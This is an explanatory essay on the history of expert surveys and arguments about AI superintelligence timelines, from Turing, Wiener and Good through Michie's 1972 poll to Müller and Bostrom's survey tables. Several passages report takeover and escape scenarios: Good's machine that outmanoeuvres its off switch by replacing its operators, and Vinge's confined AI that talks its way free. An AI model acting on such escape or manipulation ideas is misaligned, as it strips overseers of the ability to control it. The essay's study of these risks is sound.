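# Where AI scaling leads: how far researchers and the public have considered it, and how expert timelines for superintelligence compare

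## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do things that people need intelligence to do. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) writes in *If We Succeed* that the field's long-term goal has always been a general-purpose machine that quickly learns to do well at anything people do well. Several large companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, now pursue that goal or something close to it. Experts differ by decades about when such machines will arrive, and they disagree about whether anyone has properly thought through what happens afterwards. A good part of both disagreements comes from loose wording.

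### Scaling and the endpoint

Capability scaling means making AI systems more capable by using more computing power ("compute"), more data and better training methods. Developers train a large network of adjustable numbers on text, images or practice tasks, and with more compute they can train a larger network for longer. The gains follow fairly regular curves, called scaling laws, so a company can estimate before a training run roughly how much improvement its money will buy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists these laws among the forecasting inputs that have real predictive value. It also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the compute behind leading models grows four- to fivefold a year.

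The "endpoint" of continued growth in AI capability here means AI that surpasses people at every task and what then happens to people. The effects on people could range from a rapid rise in human flourishing to an extinction-level outcome, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. "Endpoint" also covers a possible intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and progress becomes many times faster within a few years.

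People can take the prospect of AI that exceeds human abilities seriously without believing that scaling alone will produce it. In a 2024 talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell called large language models (systems trained on huge amounts of text) a possible detour and denied that making them bigger is the answer, but he still told his audience to plan for such AI.

### Three levels of machine ability

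Survey designers have used nearly the same name for quite different machines. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked experts about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which they defined as a machine that can do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. The median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. This definition sets a fairly low bar, because a machine could meet it and still be worse than any good surgeon, very bad at a large minority of professions, and more expensive than the people it matched.

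Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, started from that definition and kept its name, but deliberately made it harder to meet. Their HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They excluded only aspects of tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted on a jury. This wording became the core of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts first ran in 2016 and repeated in 2022 and 2023. The survey also includes a question about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023 the forecasts for HLMI and FAOL were 69 years apart, although the two sound like almost the same event.

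*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), which reports a 2019 survey, defined "human-level machine intelligence" (also abbreviated HLMI) as machines doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Excluding up to a tenth of tasks matters a good deal if the hardest tasks are automated last. The survey kept the ESPAI wording for a separate panel sample.

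Superintelligence is a further step, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. A petition from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, as quoted in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* (2026), describes AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This definition compares AI with all humans rather than with workers, and it leaves out physical work. A date for HLMI is not a date for superintelligence, and the 2023 ESPAI asked about the step between them separately. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median respondent saw a 10% chance of AI vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty.

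The most common term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), has no fixed place among these levels. It means AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work, but forecasters define it differently. OpenAI's charter defines it by performance at most economically valuable work. One group of researchers scores AI on ten components of human cognition, and others require a system that matches the top human expert at virtually every cognitive task. An AGI date is therefore close to useless without its definition. Even specialists sometimes mix up the definitions. In one passage of a text that language models largely drafted and people checked, Sarma and colleagues pair the numbers from the 2023 ESPAI with Müller and Bostrom's less demanding wording.

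Real systems may not reach these levels in order. Russell points out that a search engine remembers very well but cannot plan, while the reverse is true of a chess program, so he expects no single moment at which AI "exceeds human intelligence". By the time AI is general, it would almost certainly already be far ahead of people in many areas. The writer Kevin Kelly goes further, arguing that "smarter than humans" means nothing because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell (2019), in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, and this has not protected them at all. His reply seems right, since the lack of a single scale makes the date vague but does not rule out the outcome.

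### Feasible is not the same as adopted

The ESPAI questions on HLMI and FAOL include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." For the survey's narrower tasks, Grace and colleagues counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. Feasibility doesn't depend on whether any employer would buy the result, so a forecast year for FAOL doesn't predict when everyone will have stopped working.

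Sarma and colleagues divide the path into capability, deployment and the transformation of society. They note that sector-wide productivity gains from electrifying American factories came two to four decades after electricity was first adopted. Software can spread much faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months). Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right. The RAND review mistakenly describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment, which was not part of the question.

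### What a timeline states

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level, usually given as a year with a probability. The best-known one comes from the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and 50% by 2047.

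"50% by 2047" means that HLMI is as likely as not to be feasible by 2047, not that researchers expect it in that year. The other 50% covers every later year and the possibility that HLMI is never feasible. Respondents were asked to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so the forecast does not account for a great war or, arguably, a ban on the research.

A single year also hides how the probability is spread over time. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives two more points from the same forecast, 20% by 2031 and 80% by 2110. The probability takes sixteen years to rise from 20% to 50%, then another sixty-three to reach 80%. Someone who hears only "2047" would not guess that the early chance is substantial or that the tail is very long. Adamczewski recommends quoting at least two points, which seems sensible.

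There are two common ways to summarise many people's forecasts. The median respondent is the person whose answer falls in the middle when all the answers are ranked. An aggregate forecast is a single probability curve that combines the forecasts of all respondents. If three people put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 5%, 10% and 90%, the median is 10%, while an aggregate made by averaging gives 35%, which is far from all three answers.

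ESPAI's 2047 is an average of this kind. Each respondent gave three pairs of year and probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's pairs, then averaged the curves' probabilities for each year. Averaging the years themselves would let extreme answers distort the result. In Adamczewski's table of raw answers, the median wait until a 90% chance of HLMI is 50 years and the mean is about 457,000, presumably because the survey team entered "never" as 100 million years.

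The raw answers also show a framing effect, a change in answers caused by the wording of a question. Half the respondents gave the number of years until HLMI reached a given probability, and their median answer for 50% was 20 years, or 2043. The other half gave the probability of HLMI within a given number of years, and their median was only 30% at 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years. Neither figure is the field's "true" opinion, and the aggregate of 2047 combines the two sets of answers.

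Some timelines come from sources other than surveys of AI researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute has questioned its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly since 2025. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, have also given timelines. Company leaders state theirs in public, often with dates only a few years away.

### What it means to have examined the endpoint

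The claim that nobody has thought about where AI scaling leads may concern individuals, a body of research or the plans of institutions, so it can be true in one sense even if people have thought about the question for decades.

The simplest way to find out how far individuals have considered where AI scaling leads is to ask them, but it is better to check whether they know the main arguments and can give reasons for their views. A probability given in a survey is weak evidence, because anyone can produce one in ten seconds about a question they have never considered. In the 2023 ESPAI, about 97% of respondents gave probabilities for how good or bad HLMI would be for humanity, but only 10.3% said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI, and 7.6% about its timing. Even those shares could be too high. Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and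 if those interested in the subject were more likely to reply, the results would have non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey hold different views from those who don't. Grace and colleagues looked for such a bias and found none large enough to matter much. Public opinion polls need the same caution, because people can say they are worried about AI without having thought much about it.

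The evidence for a body of research is different. One would look for books and papers about the endpoint, and for signs that they form a real literature, such as shared definitions, published objections and replies, and results that other people use. Then one would compare the amount of this work with everything else the field publishes. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is enough to show that somebody asked the question, but not that AI researchers as a group did, or even that they read the book.

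An institutional plan is a document in which a company or government states what it will do when AI reaches a given level and who will decide, together with some record that it has done what the document says. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published frameworks that call for extra safeguards at certain thresholds. Sarma and colleagues note that these thresholds concern specific dangerous capabilities, not general intelligence, so the frameworks are plans for stages on the way to superintelligence. Whether they amount to a plan for superintelligence itself is disputed. CBS News reported in September 2026 that the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios of AI development, believes the industry expects to work out how to control superintelligence as it goes and has "no remotely adequate plan". This criticism is about the quality of the plans, so the existence of frameworks does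 not rebut it.

### Russell's charge and two replies

The best-known accusation that AI researchers have neglected the endpoint of their work comes from Russell. At the start of *Human Compatible* (2019), he suggests that one could ask the leading figures in AI, "What if you succeed?" The idea came from a scene in the novel *Small World*, in which a young literary theorist asks a panel of eminent critics what follows if everyone agrees with them. The panelists are at a loss because they had cared more about the fight than the truth.

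Russell has repeated the charge since. He wrote in his 2019 article that the field devotes "very little thought" to what happens if it succeeds, and in his 2022 essay that the AI literature "seldom" considers the question. He argues that humans have power over the world and over other species because of their intelligence, so if they build something more intelligent, they must somehow keep power, forever, over entities more powerful than themselves. He adds that a machine with a fixed goal delivers exactly what its makers ask for, which may not be what they want. He also doesn't expect the field to stop by itself. He estimates that using general-purpose AI to bring everyone on Earth up to a comfortable standard of living has a present value of $13.5 quadrillion, far more than any sum now going into research. By the 2024 talk he was accusing companies as well as academics, because the companies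 had chosen a technology that nobody can say with high confidence is safe.

Some researchers did ask where AI would lead. When critics attributed worry about AI to ignorance, Russell answered that Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky had all raised concerns, and nobody could call them unqualified. Turing told an audience in Manchester in 1951 to expect machines to take control at some stage. These examples disprove the claim that no one asked, but not the claim that researchers seldom did, because a handful of famous names over several decades doesn't show how much of the field considered the question.

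The other reply is that the question is premature. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, made the best-known version of this argument at a San Francisco conference: "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." Fortune (2016) reported that he had no objection to committees studying the matter but did not want to sit on one. In an undated Quora answer republished by HuffPost, he made the same comparison about evil superintelligence and added that people had not even landed on Mars yet. In Ng's view, researchers have used their time sensibly by giving the endpoint little thought.

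Russell replies that if astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody knows how long a defence would take to build. He also thinks Ng's Mars comparison is wrong. Since the world is already spending heavily on ever more capable AI, he prefers to compare it to a project to move the human race to Mars without considering what people will breathe there.

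The main question is how the time until such machines arrive compares with the time needed to prepare for them, and timeline surveys estimate only the first. Some experts still give versions of Ng's reply. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told CBS News in September 2026 that present systems are nowhere near general human ability, and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expected a comprehensive match to take years, if not decades. The physicist Max Tegmark told the same outlet that people are "getting so close to being outsmarted". But the asteroid in Russell's analogy was fifty years away, so one could accept West's estimate and still think that preparation should start now.

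## 1950 to 2005: early predictions of superhuman machines and the first poll

In 1970, the statistician I. J. Good answered the already familiar objection that it was too early to think about superhuman machines. He wrote that even if an ultraintelligent machine was unlikely to arrive soon, it was "not too early to entertain the possibility", because the repercussions would be enormous. He wanted somebody to start an association for the subject and hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980. Luke Muehlhauser, blogging as lukeprog (2012), collected this passage with other early arguments in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. Good's hope went largely unmet, as mainstream AI researchers largely dropped the subject in the 1970s, within a few years of the first poll on it.

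### What Turing and Wiener expected

Turing (1951) presented *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* on The '51 Society, a BBC radio programme. He described how computers might learn and improve, and said that once machines could think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He therefore expected machines to take control, but he gave hardly any argument for this step, and people still dispute whether greater intelligence would lead to control.

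The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that people can therefore always intervene. His counterexample was a checkers program that learned from its own games. After ten to twenty hours of play and training, it could beat the man who had programmed it.

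Wiener worried mainly about speed. A machine may finish a task long before anyone understands how it did so, and by then criticism is useless. A way to stop the machine doesn't help if nobody knows in time that they should use it. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. A machine trained on war games could do far more harm, because it might win on points at the cost of the country's survival. Wiener concluded that people who start a process they can't interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

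He also compared machines to slaves. An owner wants a slave to be intelligent and subservient, but Wiener thought nobody could be completely intelligent and completely subservient at the same time.

Wiener's warning does not require a machine that is cleverer than people at everything, and he expected the brain to stay ahead at some level for a long time. The warning would hold even if superintelligence never came, but for the same reason it is less informative about the endpoint than Good's argument.

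### Good's argument, step by step

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) is a long paper, mostly about a theory of memory and meaning in networks of neurons. Its famous argument takes up a single paragraph, which starts by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".

Good assumed that people could build such a machine and thought it more likely than not that they would do so in the twentieth century. He expected it to use a very large artificial neural network that learned partly from reward and punishment. The leading systems of 2026 are neural networks, but he was wrong about the date. B. V. Bowden had argued on British television in 1962 that building a machine with human intelligence would be pointless, since it is easier to produce human brains by having children. Good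 replied, without giving a calculation, that if engineers could build a human-level machine at all, they could probably reach ultraintelligence at double the cost.

A deeper objection is that machines can't have everything that goes into human thought. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) argues that judgment, imagination and life in a body all shape human intelligence, and that standard measures don't capture them. That may well be true of people, but Good's definition concerns what a machine can do, so lacking a body matters only if some intellectual task can't be done without one.

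Good then points out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so by definition an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. But designing a machine also takes experiments, equipment and money. Good expected engineers to reach the first ultraintelligent machine by successive approximation, partly through experiment. A cleverer designer might need fewer experiments, but it would still have to wait for the results.

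From there Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. This is the weakest step, because a machine that can improve on itself once may find the next improvement harder. If each gain is half the size of the one before, the total never exceeds twice the first gain (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2), but if each gain is at least as large as the last, the total has no ceiling. Good gave no reason to expect one pattern over the other. The mathematician John von Neumann had suggested in 1949 that machines below a critical level of complexity can only build simpler machines, while those above it can build more capable ones, but this doesn't determine how large the gains would be. Still, a ceiling could lie far above human ability, which would be enough for Good's conclusion that human intelligence would be "left far behind".

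Klainerman objects to the same step for a different reason. He grants that AI systems already improve parts of their own learning process, including algorithms for training their own language models, but he denies that this amounts to a self-sustaining process. He compares it with biology, where researchers have made many components of living cells but cannot assemble a cell from them. He also asks what measurable objective could have led an optimiser from Newton's mechanics to general relativity. He was writing only weeks after OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, so he has to distinguish solving the hardest problems from inventing new concepts. It isn't obvious that an intelligence explosion needs new concepts, since a long run of good engineering might be enough.

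Good continued that if the explosion happens, the first ultraintelligent machine will be the last invention people need to make, as long as it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote the argument often leave out this condition, although the conclusion depends on it. The condition is also close to circular, because a machine that would honestly explain how to control it is already under control in the way that matters most, and people could not trust advice from any other machine.

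Good had seen the problem by 1959, when he wrote that the outcome might be utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". In 1970 he explained why an off switch might not be enough. The machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid and later replace them with robots. He concluded that people would have to watch the machine's motivation, as they do with politicians, but he didn't say how.

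The 1965 paper is nevertheless hopeful. It opens by saying that human survival depends on building the machine early. Another writer had valued the economist J. M. Keynes at £100 billion to the world, and Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain". He doubted that anyone would spend more than £100 million to build it. The writer James Barrat later reported that by 1998 Good suspected the word "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction".

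### Michie's poll

Donald Michie, who had worked with Good on codebreaking at Bletchley Park, ran the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh. In the Nature article *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. One question was how many years it would take to reach a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level".

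Michie published the answers only as a graph. *Michie Survey*, AI Impacts' short summary of the poll, reports that they were split roughly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50, and that almost nobody expected success sooner. Katja Grace, who later led the ESPAI surveys, put the median at 50 years, which meant 2022. In *Michie and overoptimism*, Grace (2015) added that almost three quarters of the predictions had not yet failed, so those respondents must have chosen 50 years or more. She counted 63 respondents, not 67, presumably because four people skipped the question.

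These figures are rough. Respondents seem to have had only five options, so anyone who expected 35 years would have had to round up or down. Michie also attached no probability to the dates, so they are not directly comparable with the 50% dates in modern surveys. Still, the poll suggests that not everyone in early AI expected quick success. Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine before 2000 was bolder than the typical respondent's forecast for a less capable machine. Grace points out that most other early predictions on record are public statements, which tend to be more optimistic.

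Most of the working specialists Michie polled in 1972 thought that success would enhance human intellectual and cultural life, not make it wither. He also asked about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered called the risk "negligible", most of the others called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming". These words can't be converted into probabilities, and Michie doesn't explain how he chose his respondents.

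In June 1972, Michie and nine others, nearly all from machine intelligence research and related industries, met at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss the social implications of their work. In *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, the historian Powell (2023) reconstructed the meeting from archives. Michie included Good's 1965 paper in the reading and gave each participant the questionnaire twice, for the first and last days. The participants listed dangers such as losing control of systems too complex to understand, aids for "political megalomaniacs" and cut-throat international competition in machine intelligence. They proposed mostly technical remedies, including research on programs that could understand other programs.

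The participants then put the matter off. John McCarthy, who had given AI its name, thought it was "too early to speculate", and the group's signed conclusion did not call for action. Powell considers this claim of prematurity disingenuous, since the participants had just spent days speculating. She attributes the delay to threats to their funding and, in McCarthy's case, to his own confident speculation that AI would help people see the consequences of their policies. Her argument that the claim was disingenuous is convincing. The evidence on motives is stronger for Michie, who knew that his grants were in danger, than for the others, and she says herself that the individual cases need more research.

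### Why the subject faded

The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, reprinted by Dr. Dobb's, listed machines that "improve themselves" among the problems on which ten men might make a significant advance in one summer. Herbert Simon then predicted that by 1967 a computer would be world chess champion and would have proved an important new theorem. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved within a generation. After Simon's deadline passed without a computer champion, it became harder for anyone to discuss where AI might lead without seeming to overpromise.

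Funding also ran short. Michie called language interpretation "the graveyard of many well-financed projects" for machine translation. In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for the government's Science Research Council. His report, submitted in 1972 and published the next year, particularly targeted Michie's group and recommended moving funds from building robots to biomedical and industrial applications. In 1973 the BBC staged a debate at the Royal Institution titled "The General Purpose Robot is a Mirage", with Lighthill, Michie and McCarthy among the speakers. Researchers had to persuade a sceptical public that their machines would ever work, so they had little reason to consider what would happen if machines became too capable.

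In a 1973 memorandum, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy still wrote that machines would ultimately do any intellectual task that people can, but faster and more reliably. Michie asked for £4,000 for a two-year study of social implications and planned follow-up conferences for 1974, 1975 and 1976, but could not find enough money or participants for any of them.

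Research that did get support increasingly dealt with narrow problems. Expert systems, for example, applied specialists' rules to one kind of decision. Writing on AI's social effects focused on existing products. Rosenberg (1988), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society*, examined expert systems, image processing, robotics and language understanding. The concerns, reasonable for 1988, included work, privacy and decision-making, but not Good's question. Grace knew of no other survey about human-level AI in the roughly thirty years after Michie's.

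A few people continued to consider the question. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in 1988 that intelligent machines threaten human existence, but that a culture without them would eventually be destroyed by a virus or an asteroid. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge revived Good's argument. He took the word "singularity" from von Neumann, who had used it for a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as before, and applied it to the creation of superhuman intelligence. Vinge said he would be surprised if such intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He also argued that locking up such a machine would not work, because a prisoner who thought a million times faster than his guards could, over years of his own time, devise "helpful advice" that happened to set him free.

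Russell and Peter Norvig closed their 1995 textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which ran to more than 900 pages, with a short section called "What if we do succeed?" The best-known warning of the period came from outside AI research, in Bill Joy's 2000 Wired article "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology were especially dangerous because they might copy themselves. He wanted people to give up research on the most dangerous of these technologies, a more limited demand than Samuel Butler's 1863 call to destroy every machine.

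## 2006 to 2019: the first surveys on superintelligence and the dispute over what researchers believed

In July 2006, the surviving participants of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop returned to the college for an anniversary conference, AI@50. Over three days, the organisers asked the audience 39 multiple-choice questions, answered on wireless voting devices. One question was when machines would be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence", a phrase that closely follows the workshop's original proposal. Of the 123 people who voted on it, 50 chose "more than 50 years", 50 chose "never", and 23 expected it within 50 years. The organisers did not publish the results, but Müller and Bostrom later obtained them and published a selection.

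The audience was sympathetic to the field. It included the founders, theoreticians and a group of graduate students funded by DARPA, the American military's research agency. The workshop's proposers had hoped for a significant advance in one summer. Fifty years later, four out of five voters thought the goal was more than fifty years away or unreachable.

The wording probably explains some of the pessimism. "Every other aspect" could include a sense of humour, so a person could vote "never" and still expect machines to do all useful work. The audience also voted on when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought with a machine, and only 15 of 110 voters chose "never".

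### A panel of comfortable scientists

In 2008, Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society. He commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI, 36 years after Michie's group had met on Lake Como. Its broad remit included the possibility that computers would reach or surpass human intelligence. Horvitz chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University, and the members included Margaret Boden, Barbara Grosz and Oren Etzioni. After several months of email and phone calls, they met in February 2009 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where molecular biologists had debated the safety of recombinant DNA in 1975.

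Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that the panelists were sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The subgroup on long-term outcomes thought the public, futurists and science-fiction writers dwelt on extreme outcomes and overlooked more ordinary problems. Its members suggested that researchers tell people how unlikely the extreme outcomes were and explain "the overall comfort of scientists in this realm".

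Horvitz and Selman didn't explain where the comfort came from. They mentioned that AI scientists found their own progress somewhat disappointing, which suggests that superhuman machines are distant but not that they would be safe. Some panelists also wanted research to define "intelligence explosion" better, and it is hard to see how the panel could be confident that an explosion was unlikely before agreeing on what would count as one. The interim report includes no vote or probabilities, so readers can't tell how many panelists felt comfortable, or how comfortable they were.

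After considering the prospect of superintelligence, the field's professional society had, on the whole, told others to worry less about it. But its panelists agreed that researchers should work on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems to avoid surprises. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces the study of that name, a much longer project hosted by Stanford University, back to the panel.

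### Polls among the enthusiasts

The AGI-09 conference, held in Washington a month after the Asilomar meeting, brought together people with very different expectations. It was for researchers who worked directly on artificial general intelligence. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) questioned 21 participants for *How long until human-level AI?* and acknowledged that only a fraction of the field's effort went toward that goal. A magazine summary, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), describes the 21 as eleven academics, six of them PhD students, and ten people from companies, independent research groups and elsewhere, including a patent attorney.

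The participants gave dates for four milestones. The median dates for a 50% chance were 2030 for passing a third-grade exam, 2040 for passing the Turing test (holding a conversation well enough to seem human) and 2045 for Nobel-quality research. Everyone placed the fourth milestone, superhuman intelligence, last or level with the others, but they disagreed about the order of the other three. One participant expected Nobel-quality work before a successful Turing test, because a machine taking the test would have to hide how clever it was.

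Goertzel and his co-authors also asked how likely a bad outcome for humanity would be if an open-source project, the US military or a private company were first to build a machine that could pass the Turing test. Four of the 21 respondents put the chance above 60% in all three cases. Others gave much lower figures, and the answers varied too widely to yield any group view.

Sandberg and Bostrom's *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011) polled attendees at a January 2011 conference on machine intelligence at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Thirty-five people responded, a response rate of about 41%. The survey defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that can substitute for humans "in virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. The median estimates were a 10% chance by 2028, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2150. Individual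 estimates of the 50% date ranged from 2030 to 3050, and two people said it would never happen.

The participants gave higher probabilities to extremely good and extremely bad outcomes from the creation of such a machine than to anything in between. Sandberg and Bostrom checked the individual forms and found that many people had given high probabilities to both extremes, so the pattern was not simply a split between optimists and pessimists.

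They also asked how much each person had thought about these issues before the conference, which few pollsters had done. On a five-point scale the average was 3.75, close to "minor research focus / sustained study". So these 35 people had considered the endpoint, and they still disagreed by centuries about the date. Respondents also estimated the probability that IBM's Watson computer would beat the human champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* the following month. The median answer was 64.5%, and Watson won, but one correct short-range forecast is very little evidence of skill at predicting 2050.

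These polls show that some informed people took human-level AI by mid-century seriously, but not how common that view was. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014) points out that people who attend an AGI conference are probably unusually optimistic about AGI. Those who expect success soon are more likely to choose the work, and people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take. But attendees also know the problem best. Sandberg and Bostrom advised taking their own results "with a large grain of salt".

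Goertzel and colleagues were less careful when they wrote that their results broadly agreed with the Dartmouth poll and a 2007 online poll by the futurist Bruce Klein. The Dartmouth poll does not fit their results, since more than 80% of its voters expected to wait over fifty years or forever. Klein's does, although AI optimists dominated it, and most of its 888 respondents expected AI to surpass human intelligence within fifty years.

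The forecast date could depend even more on the question than on who was asked. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) includes interviews from 2011 and 2012 in which Alexander Kruel asked 37 people, about half of them AGI researchers, when AI would match humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. Their median date for a 50% chance was 2035. The economist Robin Hanson asked about ten specialists how far their own subfields had come toward human-level ability in the previous twenty years. Excluding those whose subfields had already reached it, nearly all said less than a tenth of the way. If progress continued at that speed, most of AI would need more than two centuries to reach human level.

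### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

To avoid relying on a single friendly audience, Müller and Bostrom sent one questionnaire to four groups between November 2012 and May 2013. The first group had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI in Thessaloniki, which Müller had organised. Many of them were philosophers who did no technical work and distrusted claims of easy progress. The second group had taken part in two AGI conferences in Oxford in December 2012. The third was the members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, all published researchers, and the fourth was the 100 most-cited living AI authors.

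The questionnaire began with a list of research approaches, so that respondents would think about how HLMI might be built before estimating when. Müller and Bostrom then asked by what year HLMI, in their weaker sense (machines that can do most professions as well as a typical person), would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, assuming no major disruption to science. They also asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of HLMI, and within thirty. Finally, they asked respondents to divide probabilities among five long-run outcomes of HLMI for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

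| Group | Replies | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% | 90% | Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 10% | 60% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 15% | 90% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 5% | 55% | 6% |
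| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 5% | 50% | 8% |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 10% | 75% | 18% |

The dates and the chances of superintelligence are medians, while the chances of catastrophe are averages. The overall date of 2040 reflects the answers from participants at the AGI conferences, who supplied 72 of the 170 replies. The other three groups gave 2048 or 2050. AI Impacts' table of surveys mistakenly lists the figures for all respondents, including 2040, in the row for the most-cited authors.

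The most-cited authors gave dates for HLMI similar to those of the other groups. Their 10% date was the latest of the four groups, but only by a year, and their 90% date was earlier than the philosophers' or the Greek researchers'. They differed much more from the AGI researchers on whether superintelligence would soon follow. The median AGI participant gave superintelligence a 90% chance of following HLMI within thirty years, while the median most-cited author gave it 50%. Müller and Bostrom wrote in their abstract that experts expect superintelligence less than thirty years after HLMI, but this overstates how confident the most-cited authors were.

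Someone who accepted both median answers from the most-cited researchers, a 50% chance of HLMI by 2050 and a 50% chance of superintelligence within thirty years of that, would still have to accept at least a 25% chance of superintelligence by 2080. The survey's definition of superintelligence was also easier to meet than the one in Bostrom's book, because a machine could surpass everyone in "most professions" and still be poor at the rest.

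On average, the most-cited authors gave a good outcome a 60% probability, a neutral one 19% and a bad one 21%, including the 8% for catastrophe. The AGI participants averaged 53%, 12% and 36% (the total is 101% because of rounding). They worked most directly on AGI and gave human extinction or something comparable three times the probability that the most-cited authors did. Müller and Bostrom noted that the two conference groups, which they called "theoretical", were more worried than the other two, which they called "technical". The "theoretical" label doesn't quite fit the AGI group, because by Müller and Bostrom's own account most of its members did technical work. Prior interest in the subject seems at least as good an explanation, since some of the AGI group had attended a conference specifically about the impacts and risks of AGI.

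Müller and Bostrom summarized the answers to the last question as a 31% chance that superintelligence turns out bad or extremely bad. The question asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), so a respondent who expected machines to stop near human level would have been judging a world without superintelligence.

The numbers are rough for other reasons too. Müller and Bostrom left answers of "never" out of the averages. This hardly affects the 50% date, for which seven people answered "never", but it matters more for the 90% date, for which 28 people did, about a sixth. About 30 respondents also ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim" in the list of research approaches, although only two said that HLMI would never have even a 10% chance. Most of the others must have either skipped the question about dates or given a date for something they had just called unattainable.

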